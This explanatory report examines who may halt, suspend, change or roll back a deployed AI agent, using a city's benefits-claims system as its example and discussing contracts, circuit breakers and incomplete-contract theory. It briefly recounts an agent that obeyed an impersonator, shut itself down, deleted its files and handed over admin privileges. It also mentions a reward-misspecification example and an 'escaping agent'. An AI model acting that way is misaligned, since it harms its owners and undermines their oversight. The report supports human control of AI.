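# Who May Stop or Change a Deployed AI System: Control Rights in Procurement and Contract Terms

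## What does it mean to be able to stop or change a deployed system?

A control right over a deployed AI system is a contractual or legal entitlement to halt, restrict, alter, update or retire it. Many organisations buy the AI they use, so the terms of purchase largely determine who holds these rights: the buyer, the seller, or a company further up the supply chain that has no contract with the buyer. The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But a button is only equipment, and Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice: someone has to decide who may press the button, on what evidence, and who is accountable if nobody does. When an organisation buys its AI, many of these decisions are made in the contract.

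### The parties

In one hypothetical case, a city buys software to process housing benefit claims. The software is an *agent*, a language model connected to tools that let it open case files, request missing documents and approve payments. One company, the developer, trained the underlying model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs the model on its servers. An integrator connected the model to the city's case database and payment system. The vendor is the company that signed the contract with the city, and it need not have trained anything. The city is the buyer. The benefits office, which runs the agent day to day, is the operator, though some cities give that job to a contractor.

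One company can hold several of these roles. The labels in a contract also don't determine anyone's public duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that parties can divide tasks, liability and access to information between them, but they cannot choose their status under the Act if the facts indicate a different one.

Several of these parties can stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. Perez describes agentic systems the same way, with the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each able to halt a part. In the city's case, the developer can withdraw the model, the host can shut down the servers, and the benefits office can lock the agent out of the payment system. None of these actions recalls a payment that has already been sent.

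### The acts

People speak of "switching it off" as if that were one act. There are at least eight, here in rough order of severity.

| Act | In the benefits office | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one function | The agent still reads claims but no longer approves payments | Every other function |
| Withdraw credentials | The agent's passwords and digital keys stop working | A running agent that can reach nothing, unless it has other keys |
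| Isolate | Staff cut all the agent's connections and keep it for inspection | A growing pile of claims |
| Roll back a version | The earlier model or software returns | The earlier version's faults |
| Change settings | The agent gets new instructions, thresholds or permissions | The same underlying model |
| Retrain | The developer or integrator alters the model itself | A system that needs fresh testing |
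| End the service | The vendor stops supplying, or the city stops buying | A city that needs another way to process claims |
| Decommission | The city retires the system and closes its accounts | Records that the city must keep |

The order is debatable. Changing the settings can be trivial or can effectively produce a different system. A claimant waiting for rent money may find a paused payment function far worse than a retrained model.

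Withdrawing credentials comes early in the list because it takes little effort and does not depend on what the model does. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is conventional software, and whoever controls it can revoke a key, close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model outputs.

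Stopping an agent may leave its sub-agents running if they have their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture in which revoking one credential voids every credential derived from it, but a city should not assume that its vendor has built anything like it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds two conditions that translate well to procurement. The user should be able to end the agent's authority without losing the underlying account, and revocation should also stop pending automated actions. The second condition is easy to forget, but a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to deal with these one by one.

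### Right, means and authority

Being able to stop a system requires a legal right to do so, from a contract or from the law, and the technical means, a working mechanism within reach. It also requires practical authority, meaning a person who may use the mechanism without first asking a superior and who has the time and information to do so. Having some of these without the others is more common than one would expect.

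A party can claim the right to stop or change a system but lack the means to do it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The department's right to do so was in doubt, since Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order and Perez notes that the government did not state its legal basis. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access returned only on July 1. A city with a contractual right to suspend an agent's payment function has the same problem if the agent can only be shut off entirely.

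Someone can also have the means to stop or change a system without any right to do so. In one documented case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him.

Perez describes a case in which people had both the right and the means to stop a machine but did not act. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was beside him, and anyone present was entitled to press it. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped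 a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about whether such campaigns work, but they illustrate how much people's response can change while the button and the rules stay the same.

Trained professionals also often fail to stop when they should. Pilots on an unstable approach are supposed to abandon the landing and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures cited by Perez. California addressed a different version of this problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Its rules now assign practical authority in writing before anything goes wrong. Employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

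To see how often each element is missing for AI, Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. This split is only a rough guide, because it depends on language models' judgements about whether a stop that did not happen had been possible. Still, it suggests that a city buying an agent should worry at least as much about the technical means of stopping it as about the contract clause that allows the city to do so.

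The US standards institute, NIST, included part of this distinction in its voluntary risk framework, which it is now revising. Under one item, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system, as well as responsibilities that people have been assigned and understand. An organisation that has the mechanisms but has put no one in charge of them therefore meets only part of the item.

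Economists make a related distinction between *formal authority*, the right to have one's choice carried out, and *real authority*, the capacity to get it carried out in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows the distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether someone with formal authority also has real authority depends largely on information. A benefits manager who may suspend the agent at any moment but sees only a monthly summary of what it did has formal authority but little real authority.

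### What the form of deployment settles in advance

Technical means go with the place where the software runs, so much of the matter is settled before anyone drafts a clause.

If the city uses the vendor's service over the internet, the model and most of the program run on machines that the vendor or its host controls. The vendor can restrict, update or switch off the service without the city's involvement. The city can stop sending claims and cancel the keys it issued for access to its own databases, which does halt its use of the service. It can return to an earlier version only if the vendor provides a way to do so.

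If the model runs on the city's own servers, the positions largely reverse. City staff can shut the system down, restore an old version they have kept, or rewrite the agent's instructions. They may also be able to retrain the model even though the licence forbids it, in which case they again have the means without the right. The vendor cannot access the system remotely, but it can still shut it off if the software must periodically check a licence key against the vendor's servers.

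When software is embedded in a machine, whoever stands beside it can use the physical switch, if there is one, but changes to the software are often left to the manufacturer. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account and no mechanical stop to press. Cutting the power can also be a mistake. A chemical plant holds heat and pressure that an abrupt halt may release, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop for the same reason.

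Agents often mix these forms. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes, and treats as broadly true in practice, that the vendor hosts and logs the model, while the agent's runtime (the program that turns output into action) and its tools run on infrastructure that the operator controls and the vendor cannot see. Under that arrangement the city, as operator, has more power to stop the agent, because it can shut down the runtime itself, while the vendor can only cut off the model that the runtime calls. Only the vendor, however, can change the model.

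### How the contract fits together

A technology contract usually consists of several documents. Master terms set out the general relationship and may last for years. An order specifies what the city is buying, for how long and at what price. A statement of work describes any customization. The contract also incorporates policies by web link, typically including an acceptable use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the system.

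The city's say over these terms depends on what it is buying. *Contract clauses*, an Open Contracting Partnership guide for public procurement teams, advises buyers of off-the-shelf software to compare the vendor's standard licence terms with their own requirements and look for gaps. Buyers of customised systems have the chance to put their requirements into the contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* lists what those requirements should cover, and several items bear directly on control: model updates and material changes, subcontracting, and support when the contract ends.

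The documents can conflict. For example, the statement of work might let the benefits office suspend the payment function at any hour, while the master terms require thirty days' written notice. An *order of precedence* is the rule that ranks the documents and so determines which provision applies. If the master terms rank first, the office loses a power that its own staff negotiated. The vendor may also be able to rewrite a linked policy after signature, so the city needs to know whether it agreed to the page as it stood that day or to whatever the page becomes.

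The city has a contract with the vendor but usually none with the developer. If the vendor promises to keep last quarter's model available for rollback and the developer then retires that model, the city has a claim against the vendor for breach but still cannot roll back. A *flow-down* clause requires the vendor to impose certain terms on its own suppliers, so the developer would also have to keep the model available. This works only if the supplier agrees, and a small integrator that buys access on a large developer's standard terms may have little leverage to negotiate.

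### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Even a long contract will leave something out. Economists have studied what happens in such cases since the 1980s, starting from a distinction in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) between two types of right over an asset. Specific rights are those listed in the contract, and residual rights are all the rest. On their account, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book does well and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't provide for, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

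Suppose the city's contract covers pausing and termination but not rollback, and a new version of the model starts rejecting valid claims. If the model belongs to the vendor or the developer, that company decides whether to restore the old version, unless the city owns a copy on its own servers, in which case the city decides.

Grossman and Hart show that ownership matters even when the parties can bargain later. In their model, two managers sign a contract at date 0 and then each makes an investment, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that the contract cannot specify. At date 1 they face further decisions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that nobody could have described in advance. Manager $i$ receives a benefit $B_i[a_i, \phi_i(q_1, q_2)]$, which depends on that manager's own investment and, through the function $\phi_i$, on both later decisions. The owner of asset $i$ has the right to choose $q_i$. Since the parties can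 renegotiate at date 1 without cost, they always reach efficient decisions, given what they have invested. But ownership changes how they split the gains. Each manager foresees the split at date 0 and invests accordingly, so the loss comes from investments that are not made.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives a numerical example of this. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives him 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the value with the tycoon alone, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. A city that needs both its vendor and the developer to agree before it can benefit from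 a new safeguard has a similar reason not to pay for one.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes the same trap, known as the *hold-up* problem, with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant needs coal with less ash, but the contract did not define purity that finely. The mine can charge whatever price it likes because the plant has nowhere else to go. A benefits office that has rebuilt its procedures around one vendor's agent is in a similar position when it needs a change its contract does not cover.

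Hart and Moore also observe, perhaps more usefully for procurement, that an owner can act selectively, dismissing one worker and keeping the rest. Someone who just buys a service can "fire" only the whole firm, by ceasing to deal with it. A city that buys an online service without negotiating any terms can always stop using it eventually, and can block the agent's access to the city's own systems. It has to obtain specific rights to the finer acts listed above, such as rolling back one version or altering one function inside the service.

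The city is not necessarily better off holding all the residual rights. When the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission for every improvement and has less reason to think of any. If the city could veto every update, a vendor might likewise invest less in updates, including those that fix faults. A contract also helps to some extent. *Going Headless?* (2026) looks at specialist AI firms that reach customers through a general-purpose agent provider, and finds that a negotiated contract protects them better than the provider's standard terms, although the provider usually still owns the interface and the rules that route requests.

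The theory fits a running AI system imperfectly. Costless renegotiation is a reasonable simplification for print runs, but a poor one for an agent that is paying the wrong people, because the harm continues while the lawyers talk. A right to halt, agreed beforehand, is therefore more valuable than the basic model suggests. Unlike the yacht, the system may also have several owners. The model, the program, the keys and the case files may each belong to a different party, which has the last word over its own piece. For data alone, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers three possible holders of the right to decide on unforeseen uses and finds a drawback with each, from exploitation by the company that controls the data to endless consent requests for the people the data describes.

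Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the idea of incomplete contracts to AI systems themselves. A reward function, which tells a learning system how good each outcome is, resembles a contract with a worker. Designers leave gaps in it for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts: they cannot think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they can think of takes effort. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover with an equally bare contract would walk around the vase, because custom and the courts supply the missing term. They conclude that such misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. They were writing in 2018 about explicit reward functions, and a current model that takes instructions in plain language would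 presumably avoid the vase. But the city will encounter other gaps, and will want changes that neither it nor the vendor foresaw when they signed the contract.

Courts can also supply missing terms between the city and its vendor, but only once there is a dispute. That is little help to a benefits office that needs the agent to stop making payments the same day.

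## How does a contract give the buyer the power to halt a system?

The benefits office can always stop sending claims to the agent. It needs a contract clause to make the vendor stop whatever runs on the vendor's machines, and to ensure that the city does not lose money or its other rights because of a halt. Older contracts seldom contain such a clause. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Agentic AI the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), warns that agreements written for software under human direction barely cover control of an agent's behaviour. Without explicit rights, a customer may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time.

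### Termination, suspension and circuit breakers

*Termination for convenience* is a right to end the contract without giving a reason. A sample clause in Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors*, written for lawyers who buy AI tools, lets either party do this on thirty days' written notice. Thirty days is too long to wait when a city office's agent is paying the wrong people, and when the contract ends, the city loses the whole system, including the functions that worked. The vendor could also use the clause to leave the city without a claims system at a month's notice.

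*Termination for cause* requires a breach, and the vendor usually gets a *cure period*, a set number of days to fix it. Wrong payments may not even be a breach. Vendors resist promising accuracy, according to Bridge, Costales and colleagues (2026) in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, because AI is probabilistic and its accuracy depends partly on the customer's inputs. Their model agreement, drafted as a customer's opening position, includes accuracy targets, but its service-level terms let the customer terminate over a missed target only after the vendor has failed in two consecutive measurement periods. If the periods are months and the agent goes wrong on January 1, the city can't terminate under these terms until the end of February, and the vendor's February report isn't due until mid-March. The agreement leaves the customer's other remedies intact, but this one is meant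 for leaving a disappointing purchase with a partial refund and is too slow to rely on for halting a system.

Many service levels measure uptime and response time, so they would not detect an agent that stays online but makes bad payments. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes newer terms that require the vendor to pause or retrain a model even while the system is technically "available".

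Suspension of use is closer to what the office wants, because the contract survives while the agent is off. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues in National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025) that traditional rights to suspend and terminate are unlikely to make each party's position clear once an AI system starts to misbehave. The firm recommends a *circuit breaker*, an agreed mechanism that pauses or overrides the system when it crosses a defined limit. The breaker may work automatically or give a person the right to step in. Morgan Lewis describes a stronger *kill-switch right*, which lets the customer suspend the agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, even if the vendor disagrees.

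| Instrument | What must happen first | When the agent stops | The contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | The buyer gives notice | At the end of the notice period | Ends |
| Termination for cause | The vendor commits a breach and fails to cure it | After the cure period | Ends, sometimes only for the affected service |
| Suspension of use | Whatever the clause requires | When the clause allows | Continues |
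| Circuit breaker | The system crosses an agreed line | At once if automatic, otherwise when someone acts | Continues |
| Kill-switch right | The buyer sees unpredictable behaviour or a compliance risk | At once | Continues |

Lawyers don't use these names consistently. The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), a set of model clauses with one version for each side, uses "circuit-breaker" for stopping the system on the customer's instructions, which works much like a kill-switch right. A buyer can therefore learn little from a clause's name and has to read its wording part by part.

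### The parts of a halting clause

In the customer's version of that model clause, the vendor must build in a circuit-breaker that can stop the system immediately, in circumstances listed in a schedule "and upon Customer's instructions". The list is optional, but if the parties keep it, a vendor could argue that the "and" makes an instruction count only when one of the listed circumstances has also occurred. A city should insist on "or". The clause also doesn't specify whether city staff can operate the breaker themselves or must call the vendor and ask, which matters a good deal outside business hours, when the vendor may be hard to reach.

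"Customer" is also too vague, because a vendor's helpdesk that receives a call from the benefits office may want confirmation from whoever signed the contract. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that the parties' governance process identify who can suspend an agent, change its authority, require more human review or roll back a release. The city would name the manager on duty and an out-of-hours deputy, and include the contractor's staff if a contractor runs the agent. Residents might also have a role. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, proposes standing citizen bodies that could recommend pausing a city's AI systems for assessing public space. Such a body would probably be too slow for an emergency, but it might notice harms that don't appear on the office's dashboard.

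The trigger for a halt is usually the hardest part to negotiate. A right to halt for any reason is the fastest to use because there is nothing to dispute. A measured threshold looks more objective, but a small sample may not show whether it has been crossed. Suppose the contract allows a halt when more than 2% of payments are wrong, and the office checks 100 payments. Even if the true error rate is exactly 2%, about one such sample in twenty will contain five or more errors. If the office finds five errors, the vendor can correctly reply that they might be chance, and the office must then check more payments while the agent keeps making them. For acceptance tests, Mayer Brown similarly recommends testing statistically against an agreed set of cases, because an agent's outputs vary and one successful run proves little.

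It also matters whose data the parties use to settle disputes about service levels. Even the customer-side draft by Bridge and colleagues uses the vendor's data, although the customer gets reasonable access to check it. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers would also require the vendor to keep monitoring and testing the agent throughout the contract, to catch drift before it becomes a serious incident. The vendor must then tell the customer what it finds. Bridge and colleagues first ask for notice of security incidents within 24 hours of discovery, with a fallback of 72 hours from the vendor's *confirmation* of the incident. The fallback can delay notice by more than the extra 48 hours, because the clock also starts later.

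A breach of law is an awkward trigger for a different reason. If the clause requires an actual breach, the office needs a legal opinion before it can act, and the vendor's lawyers may disagree with that opinion. The vendor's version of the Society for Computers & Law clause avoids this problem for the vendor, which may trip its own breaker whenever it reasonably considers that necessary. A city could fairly ask for the same standard.

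The drafting notes to the same clause predict that vendors will resist any duty to give notice before tripping a breaker, since there may be no time. The buyer may have no time either, so the contract should let the city halt the system without prior notice and require the city to notify the vendor promptly afterward.

A contract may also give the buyer the right to stop part of a system when the product has no way to stop only that part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty agents, found documented pause or stop mechanisms for twenty. Four agents act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Some products may have undocumented controls, and vendors may have added others since the survey. Still, a city that negotiates a right to pause only the payments a system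 makes should see this demonstrated before signing.

The method used to stop an agent determines how much other work stops with it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* distinguishes a *hard stop*, which ends the agent's network connections and running programs and revokes its keys, from a *session quarantine*, which holds one suspect thread or queue of transactions while the agent keeps working. A quarantine suits an office that suspects a fault in one type of claim, but a hard stop is necessary if an intruder may be steering the agent. Neither should depend on the agent to work. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an escaping agent.

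Another clause in the contract can accidentally forbid the circuit-breaker. The Society for Computers & Law customer terms include a warranty that the system contains no disabling code, including code that the vendor intends to "limit or prevent use". This protects the city from being locked out over a disputed invoice, but read literally, it could also cover a circuit-breaker built by the vendor. The drafter should therefore make an exception for the one the parties have agreed on.

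The contract also has to say when a stopped system may resume, because none of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed gives a complete account of this. Squire Patton Boggs suggests, in the National Law Review, making completed audits and tests a condition of lifting the suspension. One such test is *shadow mode*, described by Morgan Lewis, in which the agent runs alongside the live process without influencing any decision until the customer is satisfied with it. Anthropic's restoration of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also depended on evidence. Perez recounts that access returned in stages, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the bypass the government objected to. In the city's case, the benefits office should make the final decision to restart the agent, because a vendor that could restart it once it believed the fault was fixed could override the city's halt.

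### Terms that make a halt too costly to use

A contract can grant a clear right to halt a system and still make that right hard to use, most obviously because of the expense. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the city will probably go on paying for an agent it has switched off, and it may have already paid for the whole year. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, puts the minimum annual prepayment for ChatGPT Enterprise at roughly $108,000, based on 150 seats at a reported $60 per seat per month. It also claims that termination for convenience almost never covers all of a generative AI contract. Money already spent should not, in principle, affect the decision to halt, but a manager who halts the agent must also pay temporary staff to process claims and then explain why the city is paying twice.

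Refund terms can push a buyer towards termination rather than a pause. In the service-level terms of Bridge and colleagues, the pro-rated refund comes with termination. A city with only that provision would recover money if it abandoned the agent, but not if it paused the agent for three weeks while somebody found the fault.

A duty to prove fault first does more damage because it delays the halt itself. The Society for Computers & Law clauses offer adjudication for technology disputes, which takes three months. Much of the evidence will also be in the vendor's logs. The customer's version of the clauses therefore reverses the burden of proof. If the vendor fails to keep or share the agreed records, the missing fact counts against the vendor unless it can show otherwise, although the customer must still prove causation and loss. This helps the city when it sues for its money but doesn't stop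 the agent, so the contract should let the city halt the agent first and argue about fault afterwards.

The city may also lose its warranties. Under the vendor's version of those clauses, the customer promises to use the system at all times in accordance with the user manual. If the manual prescribes a shutdown procedure and an official cuts the network connection instead, the vendor has some basis for arguing that the city broke its promise. An integrator that misses its performance targets might also blame the halt. Mayer Brown accepts that integrators need some relief when the customer causes a failure, but would require them to give prompt notice, continue the unaffected work and show by a root-cause analysis that the customer's act caused the failure. The contract could prevent most of these disputes by stating that a good-faith emergency halt is not a breach and leaves all warranties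 in force.

If nobody in the benefits office can process a claim by hand any more, the manager will hesitate to halt the agent whatever the clause allows, and this is probably a stronger deterrent than anything in the contract. The contract can require the integrator to design a fallback process. According to Mayer Brown, an integrator may have to do this even when it is not liable for an outside provider's failure. But the city has to keep staff who can run the process.

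Those people need the files. If a halt also locks the office out of its account, no one can read the half-finished claims. For a longer stop, the city needs whatever would let another system take over. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) says that a customer often cannot take the model with it, and lists substitutes such as exports of its prompts, system instructions and training data. Mayer Brown advises negotiating such rights at signing, before the customer comes to depend on the integrator and loses its leverage.

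Finally, the vendor may charge extra for the controls that stop the system. If the pause button comes only with a premium administration console, a city that bought the basic tier has a right it cannot use. The contract can avoid this by making the controls part of the product that the vendor warrants. The Texas Bar Practice sample wording does roughly this, with a warranty that the system includes interface tools sufficient for effective human oversight. The parties could still disagree about what counts as "effective human oversight", so the order should also list the pause function by name.

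### What the agent leaves unfinished

A contract that only requires the agent to stop leaves nobody responsible for its pending payments, its letters to claimants or the credentials it passed to sub-agents.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) offers a useful model, although it concerns contracts that software executes. In its template, a contract counts as terminated only after a termination routine carries out the agreed closing operations, such as refunding the client. The controller must begin termination when waiting until its next check could leave too little time to finish before the deadline. For example, if the city's payment run closed at 5 pm, the closing operations took two hours and the controller checked every hour, it would have to begin at 3 pm, because only one hour would remain at 4 pm.

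If the city halts an agent in an emergency because it made bad payments, the agent should not be the one to correct them. It therefore makes sense to halt the agent in two steps. The agent immediately loses its power to act, and then staff or a conventional program work through a list of open items. The halt is complete only when the list is empty. For the benefits office, this means holding approved payments, cancelling scheduled tasks and revoking every credential that the agent received or passed on. The office should also extend the deadlines in letters already sent, so that no claimant loses a month's rent because the agent that asked for a payslip can no longer receive it. The vendor must produce the list quickly and include anything queued on its own servers.

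The office will need the agent's logs to do this, but ending the contract can lead the vendor to delete them. The model agreement by Bridge and colleagues requires the vendor to delete customer data, expressly including logs, within thirty days of termination. The clause protects privacy, but a city that terminates after an incident could lose its evidence. It should suspend first and copy the records before it terminates. Mayer Brown recommends that the customer's access to logs, decision traces and records of tool use continue through termination and for a reasonable period afterwards.

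### The vendor's case for limits

Vendors have good reason to resist an unlimited right to halt. If fees stop whenever the agent does, a customer can turn a fixed-term contract into pay-as-you-go by suspending the service in quiet months, while keeping any discount it received for committing to the full term. Redress Compliance estimates that vendors give an average discount of 5% more for each additional year of commitment.

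An abrupt stop can also hurt people. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. A needless halt at the benefits office would delay rent payments, and the vendor could get bad press for a decision it opposed. Mayer Brown's general principle is that the party with the right and practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk of its consequences. On that view, the city can have the power to halt the system, but it should not expect the vendor to pay for a mistaken halt.

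Shared infrastructure limits the buyer's power to halt a system. A vendor that serves hundreds of customers from one model cannot shut it down just because one of them is worried. The legal news site Above the Law suggests asking who controls what before looking at the clause. A sensible compromise along those lines gives a city, as the buyer, an absolute right to shut off its own agent, credentials and connections, but no right to halt the model for other customers.

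The buyer and vendor can compromise on fees during a halt. For shutdowns that the law forces on a vendor, Terms.Law proposes that the customer receive no service credits, but that the outage count towards the threshold for termination and that fees be suspended once it passes a stated length. The parties could adapt this for a halt by the buyer. For example, the buyer could keep paying for the first two weeks and get the money back if an investigation found the vendor at fault. This would remove most of the buyer's incentive to invent emergencies. The vendor might also want a joint investigation to start within a few days, so that a pause cannot become an undeclared termination.

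If the city cannot get every term it wants, it should agree to keep paying fees during a halt before it gives up the right to halt the system quickly. A right to halt for any reason while fees continue costs the vendor very little, so the vendor has little reason to refuse it. The city can budget for a few weeks of wasted fees, but it cannot budget for the payments a faulty agent would keep making.

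## How does a contract give the buyer the power to change a system, or withhold it?

Halting a system does not fix the fault. Suppose a new law raises the amount that housing benefit claimants may earn, and the city's agent goes on applying the old limit. The benefits office can pause the agent, but somebody eventually has to make it apply the new limit. If the old limit is a setting, an official can correct it in a minute. If the agent learned it from thousands of past decisions during training, the correction may take new data, more training and the vendor's consent.

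### The layers of a system

*System instructions* are text that the model receives with every task. *Retrieval data* are documents that the agent looks up as it works, such as the city's benefit rules. *Filters* are separate checks that block certain inputs or outputs. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training. A developer's general-purpose model has *base weights*, and *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a customer's examples, produces an altered set. The conventional program around the model consists of *source code*.

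The last column of the table gives the likely position for a hosted service on ordinary terms. It is only a starting guess, because what vendors offer and commit to is still "wildly inconsistent", according to the Australian law firm Allens in its *Guide to AI procurement* (2025).

| Layer | Licence the city needs | Access and documents | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and settings | The ordinary right to use the service | An administrator account and a description of each setting | The city may change whatever the vendor exposes |
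| System instructions | A right to edit and copy them | The full current text and earlier versions | The city writes one part, and the vendor may hide the rest |
| Tools and permissions | A right to configure the connections | A list of every tool, and control of the keys | The city controls keys to its own systems, the integrator the connecting code |
| Retrieval data | Rights in the documents | A way to add, remove and re-index documents | The city controls the content, the vendor the search |
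| Filters | Permission to loosen as well as tighten them | Filter settings and a record of what they blocked | The city may add filters but not remove the vendor's |
| Fine-tuned weights | A right to train the model and use the result | Training examples, test results, and a training service or the weights | Negotiable, often use during the term only |
| Base weights | A right to modify the developer's model | The weights, suitable hardware and specialists | Withheld, unless the developer publishes them |
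| Source code | A right to copy and modify it | The code, build instructions and a list of outside components | Withheld, sometimes held in escrow |

The city has most control near the top, where its staff can fix many faults without access to the model, but such fixes may be unreliable. If the office adds the new earnings limit to the instructions while the fine-tuned weights still bias the agent towards the old one, the agent may get most claims right and some wrong. Having the conventional program compare the claimant's earnings with the limit would be safer. The city can arrange this before signing by requiring the integrator to give city staff an editable setting for every figure that the law may change. This costs little while the integrator is still designing the system, and much more afterwards.

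### Owning the customised parts

If the city pays an integrator to fine-tune a model on 50,000 past decisions, it may expect to own the result. *Contract Architecture*, by the law firm Ward and Smith, lists three possibilities: the customer owns the fine-tuned model, has a licence to it, or may only use it during the contract. The firm also recommends that the contract settle what happens to the model at termination and let each party keep its existing intellectual property, so the developer keeps the base model.

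Owning the customised part of a system has limited value without access to the base model. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file that works only with the base model it was trained on. A city that owns this file but loses access to the base model cannot run it. The city needs a continuing licence to the base model or, failing that, the materials for customising a different one. Allens advises buyers to define which datasets, algorithms and documents the vendor must hand back when the contract ends, including the system's operating history. For the benefits office, the most valuable item may be the set of past claims with correct answers, which it can use to train and test any successor.

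### Reverse engineering and escrow

The city might try to work out a withheld layer, for example by sending the model many questions and training a copy on the answers. Contracts commonly forbid this. Even National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), which is written for customers, recommends banning attempts to extract a model's weights or get around its safeguards. A broadly worded ban could also stop an official from probing the agent to learn why it keeps rejecting claims from people with two jobs. The article also proposes giving customers a right to *red-team* the system, or deliberately try to make it fail, so the ban should expressly exempt such tests.

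*Escrow* can give the buyer lawful access to source code or weights that the vendor withholds. The vendor deposits them with a neutral third party, which releases them to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, typically that the vendor becomes insolvent or abandons the product. A solvent vendor that still supports the product can probably refuse to make a change without triggering a release.

Even after a release, the city may hold files it can't run. An integrator cannot deposit base weights that belong to the developer. The deposit may be two versions old, and the system may depend on outside services, special chips or knowledge that only a former engineer has. The city also needs permission to alter the files. It can find most of these problems early by having engineers who don't work for the vendor build the system from the deposit on empty machines and run some old claims through it.

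### When every alteration has a price

For layers the city cannot change on its own, the contract usually provides a *change order*, an agreed amendment to the scope, price or schedule of the work. The city describes what it wants, the vendor quotes a price, and work on the change begins only after both sign. By then the vendor has no competitors for the job, much like the coal mine in Hart's example.

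The buyer's power to change a system depends heavily on what the original price covers. Allens recommends that buyers describe the problem rather than the solution when inviting bids, then write detailed specifications once they have chosen a product. The detail is meant to stop the vendor from arguing that the scope has grown and charging more. But detail can also work against the buyer. If the specification lists last year's earnings limit as a number, the vendor can call the new limit an extra, whereas updating the limit is maintenance if the specification requires the agent to apply current benefit law. The firm also suggests agreeing in advance who pays for retraining when new data or a new operating environment makes it necessary.

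A vendor can fairly refuse to promise unlimited free changes, but it may welcome a contract that allows for some changes. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the US military. He concluded that they prefer flexible, iterative contracts to fixed requirements. A city's contract could include an annual allowance of changes, fixed hourly rates for further changes, and a deadline for quotes. The vendor should start urgent corrections even if the parties haven't yet agreed on the price.

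Ward and Smith also recommend *step-in rights*, which let a customer take specified actions itself when the vendor fails repeatedly. These rights are of little use for a hosted system unless the vendor also gives the customer access to whatever needs fixing.

### Refusing or reversing a change

Sometimes the city will want the agent to stay as it is. A *fixed version* is one that the vendor agrees to keep supplying unchanged until a stated date. Ward and Smith list these support periods among the service levels, along with uptime. The contract should define "unchanged" to cover more than the weights, because a vendor could also affect claimants by rewriting hidden instructions or tightening a filter.

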